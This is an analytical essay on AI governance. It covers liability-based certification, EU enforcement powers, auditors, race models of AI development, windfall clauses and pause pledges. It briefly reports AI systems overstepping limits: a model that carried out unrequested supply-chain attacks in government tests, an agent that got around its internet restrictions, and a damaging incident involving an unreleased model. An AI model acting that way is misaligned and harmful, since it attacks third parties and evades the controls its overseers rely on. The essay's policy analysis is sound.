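Scherer designed an agency that could influence developers without being able to ban anything. The abstract of his article calls this an "indirect form of AI regulation based on differential tort liability". Tort law covers civil claims for harm, and the liability is "differential" because it depends on whether the agency has certified the system. His Artificial Intelligence Development Act would work as follows:

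1. Legislators create the agency and state its purpose, which is to ensure that AI is safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests.
2. A board of governors defines artificial intelligence, subject to the legislature's approval. It also publishes the standards for a certificate, such as the risk of physical harm and the means of human control.
3. A developer tests its system in a closed environment. The agency's rules might forbid networked computers, access to 3-D printers or systems above a certain level of computing power.
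4. The developer applies for a certificate and hands over the complete source code, the test results and any other information relevant to safety. Agency staff then run their own tests.
5. The agency grants the certificate, perhaps only for certain uses, or refuses it. The developer may sell the system in either case.
6. If a certified system causes harm, the victim has to prove negligence. If the system has no certificate, its developers, sellers and operators are strictly liable, and the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them.

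A company might certify one version and sell another, so courts would decide whether the system that caused the harm matched the certified design. If somebody had modified it, strict liability would begin at the point in the chain of companies where the change was made. Scherer also wanted a quicker procedure for new versions, like the one for generic drugs. Software that changes every few weeks would need such a procedure.

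He gave safety decisions to an agency because he distrusted courts as judges of new technology. Lawyers pick the cases that pay best, which may not involve the most dangerous systems, and a party with enough money can usually find an expert to support its side. Agency specialists would be harder to fool, but they might come to depend on the industry for jobs and information, and a certificate worth millions of dollars would make that problem worse.

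### The developer's choice

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in damage. If it does, there is a 20% chance that a court will find the developer negligent. Assume for now that a certificate costs $2 million and does not make an accident less likely.

| | Without a certificate | With a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that the developer must pay after an accident | 100% | 20% |
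| Expected liability | $5 million | $1 million |
| Cost of the certificate | – | $2 million |
| Total expected cost | $5 million | $3 million |

The certificate saves the developer $2 million on average, so a developer trying to keep its costs down will apply. It would apply at any price below $4 million. At a price of $2 million, the certificate would be worth buying if the chance of being found negligent was below 60%.

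Victims bear the $4 million reduction in liability, because in four out of five accidents they could not prove negligence and would receive nothing from the developer. Society gains from the arrangement only if applying for a certificate makes systems safer. With $500 million at stake, the certificate would be worth its price if the agency's tests and the developer's preparations for them cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.6% or less.

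The incentive to seek certification is strongest for the riskiest products. A developer whose system has a 10% chance of the same accident would save $38 million with a certificate, while one whose system has a chance below 0.5% would be better off without one. This is useful if the agency's tests are good, because developers would submit the products that most need examination, but if the tests are poor, the agency would be giving legal protection to dangerous systems.

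### Where the incentive fails

A company cannot pay more than it owns. If the developer has only $50 million, an accident without a certificate costs it all of that and leaves the victims with $450 million in losses. Its expected liability is $500,000. A certificate would reduce this to $100,000 but cost $2 million, so the company does better without one. On these figures, so would any developer worth less than $250 million.

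Scherer's rule that victims can recover full damages from any company in the chain partly solves this problem. A hospital that uses an uncertified system could owe the full $500 million, so its lawyers would probably insist on a certificate. But the rule doesn't help if a start-up sells directly to customers who have no more money than it does.

Scherer also wanted a fund to pay victims when everyone responsible for a certified system is insolvent. If the small developer had bought a certificate and a court found it negligent, the fund would pay the missing $450 million. The expected cost is 1% of 20% of that amount, or $900,000 per such system, almost half the assumed price of the certificate. Victims of uncertified systems could not use the fund, even though developers with little to lose are more likely to skip certification.

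Companies have no additional financial reason to prevent damage that exceeds their total wealth. For example, a developer that a $50 billion accident would bankrupt has no more financial reason to prevent one that costs $500 billion. Scherer acknowledged that a catastrophic risk might require a stricter system like the FDA's, under which nobody could sell a product without approval.

Even the FDA's approach would miss some harms, because a system can cause harm before anyone sells it. For example, OpenAI had not released the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Under Scherer's scheme, OpenAI would have avoided strict liability if it had followed the agency's rules on closed testing, and Hugging Face would have had to prove negligence. Those rules would therefore have mattered more than the certificate.

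SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, revived the idea of optional certification. Under the original version, the state's attorney general would license private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs), and a certificate would help the developer defend itself in court. MeriTalk quotes Freedman, a supporter of MROs, as saying that a certificate would count as evidence "that you met a standard of care" in a negligence claim. A certifier could refuse or withdraw its approval but could not stop a sale, because certification would be optional.

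SB 813 would give developers less incentive to seek certification than Scherer's proposal would have. Scherer would have made uncertified developers strictly liable, whereas under SB 813 they would mostly face the same negligence claims as now. In the example, an uncertified developer's expected liability under SB 813 would be $1 million. A certificate could save the developer at most that much, so the developer would not pay $2 million for one unless customers or insurers demanded it.

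### The case against a general regulator

Some of the best-informed early authors did not want an AI agency. Stanford's study panel concluded that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", in a passage quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* The panel argued that AI has no clear definition and that its risks differ greatly from one use to another. Scherer agreed that AI is hard to define and left the definition to the agency he proposed. The variety of risks is perhaps the better argument. Officials who regulate cars already know about braking distances and crash tests, but a new agency would have to learn the equivalent for cars, medical scanners and trading software all at once.

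In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) expected the US to need "new or retooled laws" within its system of separate rules for each industry. The panel wanted policies that would encourage useful innovation and spread expertise, and rejected "more" or "stricter" regulation as a goal in itself.

The *Guidelines for the Future* chapter of AI100's report describes a study by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of corporate privacy practices in the United States and four European countries. Strict, detailed rules in Spain and France led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. In the United States and Germany, vaguer goals combined with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement led companies to hire privacy specialists and take more responsibility. The panel inferred that AI regulators should also avoid narrow compliance rules.

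That is a reasonable inference, but five countries are a small sample, and they differ in much besides their privacy laws. The approach also relies on journalists, campaigners and courts to notice failures and punish them. This can work when a company misuses customers' data, because later customers benefit from the lesson. It is less suitable for an accident too large to allow a second attempt. The panel's examples show that it wanted "meaningful enforcement", so the study does not justify leaving companies to themselves.

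The White House reached a similar conclusion after asking for public comments. According to Morgan Lewis' *Smart Regulations* (2016), commenters generally thought that existing regulation was sufficient, with changes only where necessary. The American Action Forum quotes the White House report as saying that "broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at this time". Officials still wanted existing agencies to change, and Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) describes a suggestion that government employees rotate through different jobs and sectors so that they understand new technology well enough to regulate it.

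The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field". "Sector-wide" regulations here are rules for AI as a whole, whereas the Stanford panel's "sector-specific" rules are for particular industries that use AI. The committee objected only to the timing, and in the same sentence it called for careful scrutiny of AI to begin at once. Some witnesses had warned that early rules could hold back a young industry, and one wanted regulators to wait until tests of driverless cars had produced more information.

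The case for existing regulators remains strong for a driverless car or a bank's credit model. It is weaker for general-purpose models, which hardly existed in 2016. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and look for flaws in a browser, so no single industry's regulator is responsible for it. Lawmakers have also partly avoided the problem of defining AI by writing laws that apply above a certain amount of training computation. The EU AI Act combines rules for particular uses with separate rules for general-purpose models.

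### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can demand documents, evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. These powers give it much more access than Altman's agency would have had. They are close to what Scherer wanted, except that providers do not have to submit every new model for approval.

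Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission's order would apply only to the EU market. It could not make a company in California halt a training run or stop using a model in its own research. An unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face incident could do damage before anyone offered it in Europe.

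By early October, the Commission had held these powers for about two months, too short a time to judge how willing it is to use the strongest of them. It must give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before imposing a fine, so even a case opened on the first day might well be unfinished. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

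### Institutes, auditors and embedded evaluators

Most of the other bodies that check frontier developers, or would under recent bills and pledges, can get information but cannot issue such an order.

| Body | What it does | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Demands information, evaluates models and can impose fines | Yes, in the EU market |
| UK and US government institutes | Test models that companies agree to share | No |
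| Auditors under Illinois SB 315 | Audit frontier developers every year from 2028 | Not by themselves |
| State register under California AB 1405, as introduced | Enrols AI auditors and receives complaints about them | No |
| Certifiers under California SB 813, as introduced | Certify developers that apply | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Would check Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from inside | Only if the company agrees |
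| Auditors under the White House Accord | Would review the six signatories | Only if the company agrees |

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depend on voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements can produce valuable information. The British institute tested OpenAI's Astra before its release, with the company's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its task. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

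The institute published these results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began to release Astra. OpenAI may well have seen them earlier, and the released model has filters that the tested one lacked. But the institute could not have prevented the release, even if it had considered it a mistake.

Illinois's auditors will have a legal basis, unlike the institutes' testers. But an annual audit is slow for this industry. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity within about seven months, so models could reach both levels between two audits. An auditor's finding also doesn't stop anything unless a regulator, a court or the company acts on it.

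As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed people to report misconduct by them. This would address one weakness of private checking, that a company can choose a lenient auditor. The bill would not by itself require any developer to have an audit.

Embedded evaluators would work inside an AI company for longer than a visiting auditor. Dario Amodei proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), alongside a call to slow development, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026).

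In the Hugging Face incident, an evaluator who could read internal reports and question staff might have connected the warning signs that OpenAI missed. METR and Redwood Research came in only after the attack.

The value of the pledge therefore depends on its terms. Evaluators would need access to unreleased models, freedom to choose what to investigate, and permission to report a danger to the authorities without the company's consent. They would also need protection from dismissal for unwelcome findings, since the company could otherwise remove them as easily as Google dissolved its council. Even then they could not halt a model, but they could make it much harder for a company to continue without outsiders knowing.

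The White House Accord adds an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee at each of its six signatories. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (September 2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor's position resembles that of an accountant who examines a company's books, except that the company decides what to do if the auditor finds a model unsafe. A listed company may face action from regulators and the stock exchange if an accountant refuses to approve its accounts.

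## Competition between developers and the sharing of benefits

A company that delays a model on its auditor's advice may lose customers to a rival that goes ahead. Several early authors feared a stronger version of this problem, in which the first team to build a very capable machine gains so much that every team has a reason to skimp on safety. Under principle 5 of the Asilomar list, teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards".

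*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) collected reactions to that principle. Elon Musk had recently argued that companies have to race because a competitor would otherwise crush them. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, supported the principle but thought it would be hard to police. The psychologist Joshua Greene thought developers cut corners only if they expect a disproportionate share of the benefits, while the added risk falls on people in general. If he is right, an agreement to share the benefits would also make AI safer.

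### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, had already put the fear into mathematical form. Their model has *n* teams competing to build the first true AI, and four other quantities:

- *Capability*, *c*, is a team's skill at building AI. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
- *Safety*, *s*, is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
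- The maximum, *µ*, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is low, a team can overtake a much more skilled rival by dropping precautions.
- *Enmity*, *e*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing to another.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

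Armstrong and his co-authors calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In one case, there are two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level, *s*, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster is now 0.01 higher, so it loses 0.005. Each team therefore gains by cutting safety until *s* falls to 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

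If both teams chose complete safety, each would have an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0.25 at the equilibrium. Neither team can reach this outcome alone, because a team that raised its safety to 1 while its rival stayed at 0.5 would win only one race in eight.

Suppose instead that each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. In this example, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, and the more capable team wins. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67%.

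If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. Its rival could then catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster. The lead, and therefore the safety level, averages 1/3, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

The general formulas for the chance of disaster, when µ is low enough for the condition in the last column to hold, are:

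| What teams know | Chance of disaster | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − µ/(*en*) | µ < *en* |
| Their own capability | 1 − µ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] | µ < *en* − *e* + 1 |
| All capabilities | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] | µ < *e* |

Above these limits, the risk is zero in the first case and keeps falling as µ rises in the other two. In the next table, only one quantity changes at a time.

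| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity (*e*) between teams. It is also safer when µ is higher, because skill then matters more and cutting corners helps less. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

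Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that ignorance is the safest condition. They thought developers in 2013 were close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores and release models that their rivals can try, so the right-hand column probably describes 2026 better.

### What the result depends on

Nobody has measured enmity or µ, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that one team wins everything, that precautions always slow a team down and that each team knows how much risk it is taking. John Havens of IEEE told Conn that cutting corners on safety also reduces innovation, because companies that take standards seriously find ways to build trust in their products. If customers pay for that trust, some precautions would help a company compete.

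An enmity of 1 is extreme for a company, because it would mean the company considers losing the market to a competitor as bad as a disaster that might kill its own staff. Such enmity is easier to imagine between hostile governments.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) identifies another assumption, that a disaster affects all the firms equally. This is reasonable for a machine that escapes human control, but it is a poor assumption when the damage falls mainly on the developer, as when a faulty product leads to lawsuits, because a rival can avoid that damage by being slower and more careful.

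*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which no threat of shared disaster is large enough to make everyone slow down. A player that holds back gives up the prize and can still suffer the disaster if a rival causes it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that racing is not in a racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too.

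The case for slowing down depends on how rivals respond. Suppose each of two countries adds ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by racing. If one slows down and the other races regardless, the risk is still 10% and the first country loses the race. If the other slows down too, the risk falls from 20% to zero. Neither country can observe in advance how the other will respond.

### Cooperation, openness and a head start

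The model points to two remedies, fewer teams and less enmity. Armstrong and his co-authors recommended merging projects, building trust and agreeing on common aims. The founders of the Partnership on AI similarly promised in their tenets to strive for a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers. Conn noted that most members were Western organisations, while companies in China and elsewhere were trying to catch up.

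Neither the tenets nor principle 5 gives teams a way to check on each other, and in the model they need one. Suppose the two teams in the first example agree on complete safety. A team that secretly cuts its safety to 0.82 raises its own expected value from 0.50 to 0.54 and lowers the honest team's from 0.50 to 0.34. The gain is small, so even a modest penalty could remove it if someone detects the cheating.

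IEEE's committee on AGI and superintelligence wanted teams to share their safety research but to be cautious about publishing other results. This fits the model fairly well, since a shared safety technique can make precautions easier for everyone, whereas news of a rival's progress can make teams take more risks. But safety research is not always clearly separate from other research. Training a language model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as alignment research, and it also made chatbots much more useful and profitable. Secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust one another.

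Altman wanted to influence who won the race. He wrote that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he proposed generous research funding for groups that followed the rules. The model supports his proposal when teams know each other's capabilities. If funding increases a careful team's lead from 0.3 to 0.8, the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 20%, because the team can take more precautions and still win.

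However, a government has to identify the good guys correctly, and a rival government can fund its own team. If both teams gain 0.5 in capability, the lead is still 0.3, so the funding has not helped.

### Who receives the benefits and who pays

Bostrom's common good principle would make losing the race to build superintelligence matter less, because everyone would benefit whoever built it. Asilomar's principle 23 adopts the idea. Under principles 14 and 15, which apply it to AI in general, the technology should benefit and empower as many people as possible, and all of humanity should share in the prosperity it creates. The Partnership on AI's first tenet has almost the same wording as principle 14.

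The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave the Future of Life Institute a separate safety argument for sharing AI's benefits. He expected people in a violent or very unequal society to be more likely to misuse AI, so he considered benefit for all central to safety.

None of these principles specifies how much anyone should receive. Hibbard objected in his article for SSEC that a country could satisfy principles 14 and 15 with subsistence payments to people who lose their jobs, even if others became enormously rich. The amount each person receives also depends on how many people share the benefits. If AI produced an extra $1 trillion a year, each person would receive $125 if governments divided it equally among eight billion people, or about $2,900 if they divided it equally among 340 million Americans.

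The White House report focused more on wages. Officials expected automation to hurt low-paid workers most and perhaps to widen the wage gap between more and less educated workers. They promised another report on jobs by the end of 2016. Members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to monitor employment and encourage training in digital skills. They also warned that wealth and influence might become concentrated among a few people.

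No early document specified who would pay for sharing the benefits. Delvaux's draft for the European Parliament came closest, suggesting that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results so that governments could use the figures for taxes and social security contributions. Members of the Parliament removed this suggestion, along with the passage on basic income.

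Elsewhere in his book, Bostrom sketched a method for sharing the benefits, called a *windfall clause*. A company would promise to pay its shareholders as usual up to a very high level of profit, such as $1 trillion a year, and to distribute anything above that among all of humanity. The promise costs almost nothing today because hardly any company expects such profits. With a $1 trillion threshold, a company that made $1.5 trillion in a year would distribute $500 billion, or $62.50 for each of eight billion people.

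A windfall clause could also reduce racing, but only if companies care about more than profit. Suppose a company values the profits from winning at 75 and everything else it would lose in a disaster at 25. If a rival won safely, it would lose only the profits, or 75 out of 100, so its enmity is 0.75. A clause that cut the profits to 25 would lower its enmity to 25 out of 50, or 0.5. With two such companies and µ = 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 33% to zero if they knew nothing about their capabilities, and from 56% to 42% if they knew everything about them. A company that cared only about profit would have an enmity of 1 with or without the clause, so a smaller prize would not make it more careful.

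### OpenAI's Charter and its profit cap

OpenAI made the most specific promise to stop racing. In its Charter of April 2018, the company worried that late-stage AGI development might become a competitive race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

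OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. In the model presented in "Racing to the Precipice", this would reduce two teams to one when racing is most dangerous. The promise goes further than Asilomar's principle 5, under which both teams would continue but cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. However, OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is, and a company can easily find fault with a competitor's safety record. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the promise.

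OpenAI also adopted a form of windfall clause. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and created a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the non-profit would receive the rest. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The restructuring removed the cap and gave the non-profit about 26% of the shares, with a right to more if the company's value rose far enough.

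The new arrangement gives the non-profit more if OpenAI does moderately well and less if it does extremely well. Suppose the old caps had totalled $500 billion. If the company produced $400 billion for its owners, the non-profit would have received nothing under the caps, compared with $104 billion from a 26% share. If it produced $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4.5 trillion under the caps, compared with $1.3 trillion now, before any extra shares. Bostrom's common good principle was meant for the second case, because it concerns superintelligence rather than ordinary commercial success.

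### Pausing alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the race model with all capabilities known, in which the leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows. A company in a close race would have the most reason to skimp on precautions, and the revised policy would not require it to pause.

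That summer, however, both companies slowed some of their work without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and use with software tools for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The company set no end date and would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

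These pauses count against the simplest version of the race argument, that no company will slow down alone. They do not refute the model, because the incidents threatened the companies' own reputations and legal position, whereas the model assumes a disaster harms every team equally. A two-week pause is also a short delay in a race that lasts years. OpenAI's open-ended pause in September was a more serious test.

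### Pausing together

In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement, one copy of which lists 1,171 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted governments to have the option of a pause but did not ask for one, and argued that competitive pressure keeps any single company or country from slowing down.

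Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the companies in the race, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", as the race model predicts. The signatories disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves.

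Amodei, who had signed the statement, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, followed by coordinated safety standards among companies in democratic countries and, eventually, global agreements. Altman and Musk agreed the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Three days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

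Companies that agree to slow AI development may break competition law. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an American court could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which may violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection. Cooperation under Asilomar's principle 5 could raise the same problem, depending on what the teams agree to do. Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour is probably much safer legally than agreeing to delay a product. A government could solve this by exempting pacing agreements from competition law or imposing the same limit on every company.

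Amodei's second essay turned to legislation, and its proposed principles include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A legal limit would prevent secret cheating only if inspectors could measure how fast a company's AI was improving its successors.

The US government was unlikely to impose a slowdown. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reported that President Trump rejected calls for one for fear of losing ground to China. CBS News quoted him in late September as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, September 2026). He reasoned like a team in the race model that expects its rival to continue. Altman had answered the same worry differently in 2015, when he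 thought the American lead was large enough to survive a little regulation.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to talk. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Neither measure limits how fast anyone develops AI. An incident channel could still be useful, because each government would learn how systems fail without having to reveal how capable its best ones are. IEEE's committee made a similar distinction between safety research and other results.

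### A prohibition instead of a principle

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which is much stricter than its Asilomar principles. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute listed 134,015 signatures in June 2026, more than 23 times as many as the Asilomar principles had.

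Principle 23 concerns the purpose of superintelligence. A developer could claim to be serving humanity, as most do, and start work immediately. The Statement's conditions concern evidence and consent, and a developer cannot meet either by itself, so good intentions would not be enough for it to proceed.

The Statement would also deal with racing more directly than sharing the benefits would. Sharing only weakens the incentive to race, whereas an effective prohibition would remove it. But a prohibition has to cover everyone, because stopping careful companies while one reckless government continued could be worse than the race. The Statement does not name an enforcing body or define how much agreement would count as a consensus. A letter can do little alone, as an earlier one from the institute showed. In March 2023 it called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful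 than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading developers carried on.

### Autonomous weapons

Asilomar's principle 18 reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." These weapons select and attack targets without human control. The principle has little to do with superintelligence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed the principles, told the Future of Life Institute that he was worried about "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians. Hibbard supported the principle but pointed out that it does not cover economic and political races, which he thought could also have results that most people would not want.

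The Future of Life Institute followed the principle with a pledge in June 2018, whose signatories agreed that people should never let a machine decide to take a human life. The institute counts 5,218 signatures. A pledge by researchers can deprive weapons makers of some expertise, but it does not bind a government.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. At the 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States and others opposed binding limits, and the members returned the matter to a group of experts, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

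The next review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. By then the experts had drawn up "elements for an instrument", and campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol from them (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries unsuccessfully proposed opening negotiations. Stanciuc reported in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States for weaker language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

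The members agreed instead to spend two years developing a possible instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talks while autonomous weapons were already enabling atrocities. Nakamitsu has a point, since the members had never agreed to draft anything before. But a country that opposes binding rules can block them again in 2028.

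In October 2026, 163 states supported negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. Those states could write their own treaty, as many governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Campaigners suggested this route after the failure in 2021. It would avoid a Russian veto, but it would not bind Russia or any other military power that refused to join, and principle 18 depends most on those countries.

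## What became of the proposals

Principle 18 never became a treaty, and no legislature has enacted any of the other early documents as it stood. Parts of them did reach later laws, standards and resolutions, but how much they contributed is harder to establish, because two texts can be similar without one being based on the other. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires stop buttons, and the European Parliament had asked for kill switches seven years earlier. But European law already required emergency stops on most factory machines, and the Act's drafters may have had those in mind. Showing that one text drew on another requires better evidence, such as a citation, a statement by the drafters or a record that the same people worked on both.

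### From the European Parliament to the AI Act

Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues noted in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) that the resolution contained various requests for further work by the Commission. The Commission's expert group on liability answered one of these requests by rejecting legal personality for machines.

A second body, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, published ethics guidelines in April 2019 that set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. Recital 27 of the AI Act cites the guidelines and lists all seven.

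The link between the guidelines and the resolution is weaker. The group based its ethical principles partly on *AI4People* (2018), in which Luciano Floridi and colleagues condensed six earlier sets of principles into five principles. The six sets included the Asilomar principles, the Partnership on AI's tenets and the second version of IEEE's text, but not the European Parliament's resolution.

The 2017 resolution reached the Act by a different path, through later resolutions. In October 2020 the Parliament adopted resolutions on AI ethics and liability, both of which cite the 2017 one. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its explanatory memorandum named the 2020 resolutions and presented the proposal as partly a response to the Parliament's requests. By then, the focus had shifted from robots to AI systems in general.

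### From Japan's principles to the G20

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly high-income countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019. A month later, ministers of the Group of 20 (G20) major economies agreed on a set of principles. Daly and colleagues report that these derive from the OECD's and, like them, are non-binding. The agreement extended the principles to China and Russia, which belong to the G20 but not the OECD.

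There is good evidence that Japanese officials kept AI on the agenda. A year after presenting its principles to the G7, Japan's communications ministry helped to organise an OECD conference on AI in Paris. Japan also chaired the G20 in 2019.

The evidence that their wording survived is weaker. Transparency, safety, security and accountability appear in both lists, but also in most others. Controllability is a better test because it was less common. The OECD's 2019 text has no separate principle for it, but a 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. Many others had asked for the same thing by then, so Japan's paper may not have influenced the revision.

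The OECD's work did influence binding law. European legislators closely aligned the AI Act's definition of an AI system with the OECD's, which had been revised in 2023. The documented link is to the OECD, not to the one-page paper of 2016.

### From IEEE's draft to its standards

IEEE's draft is the easiest proposal to trace because IEEE also wrote the standards that came out of it. Winfield worked on both the 2016 chapter on general principles and IEEE 7001, the transparency standard that followed from it. The 7000 series also includes a procedure for addressing ethical concerns during design (IEEE 7000), a standard on algorithmic bias (IEEE 7003) and one on fail-safe design (IEEE 7009).

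The committee on AGI and superintelligence had less success, and its proposal for review boards did not become a standard in the series. A working group could define five levels of transparency for existing robots, but in the late 2010s it had no very capable system to test a review on.

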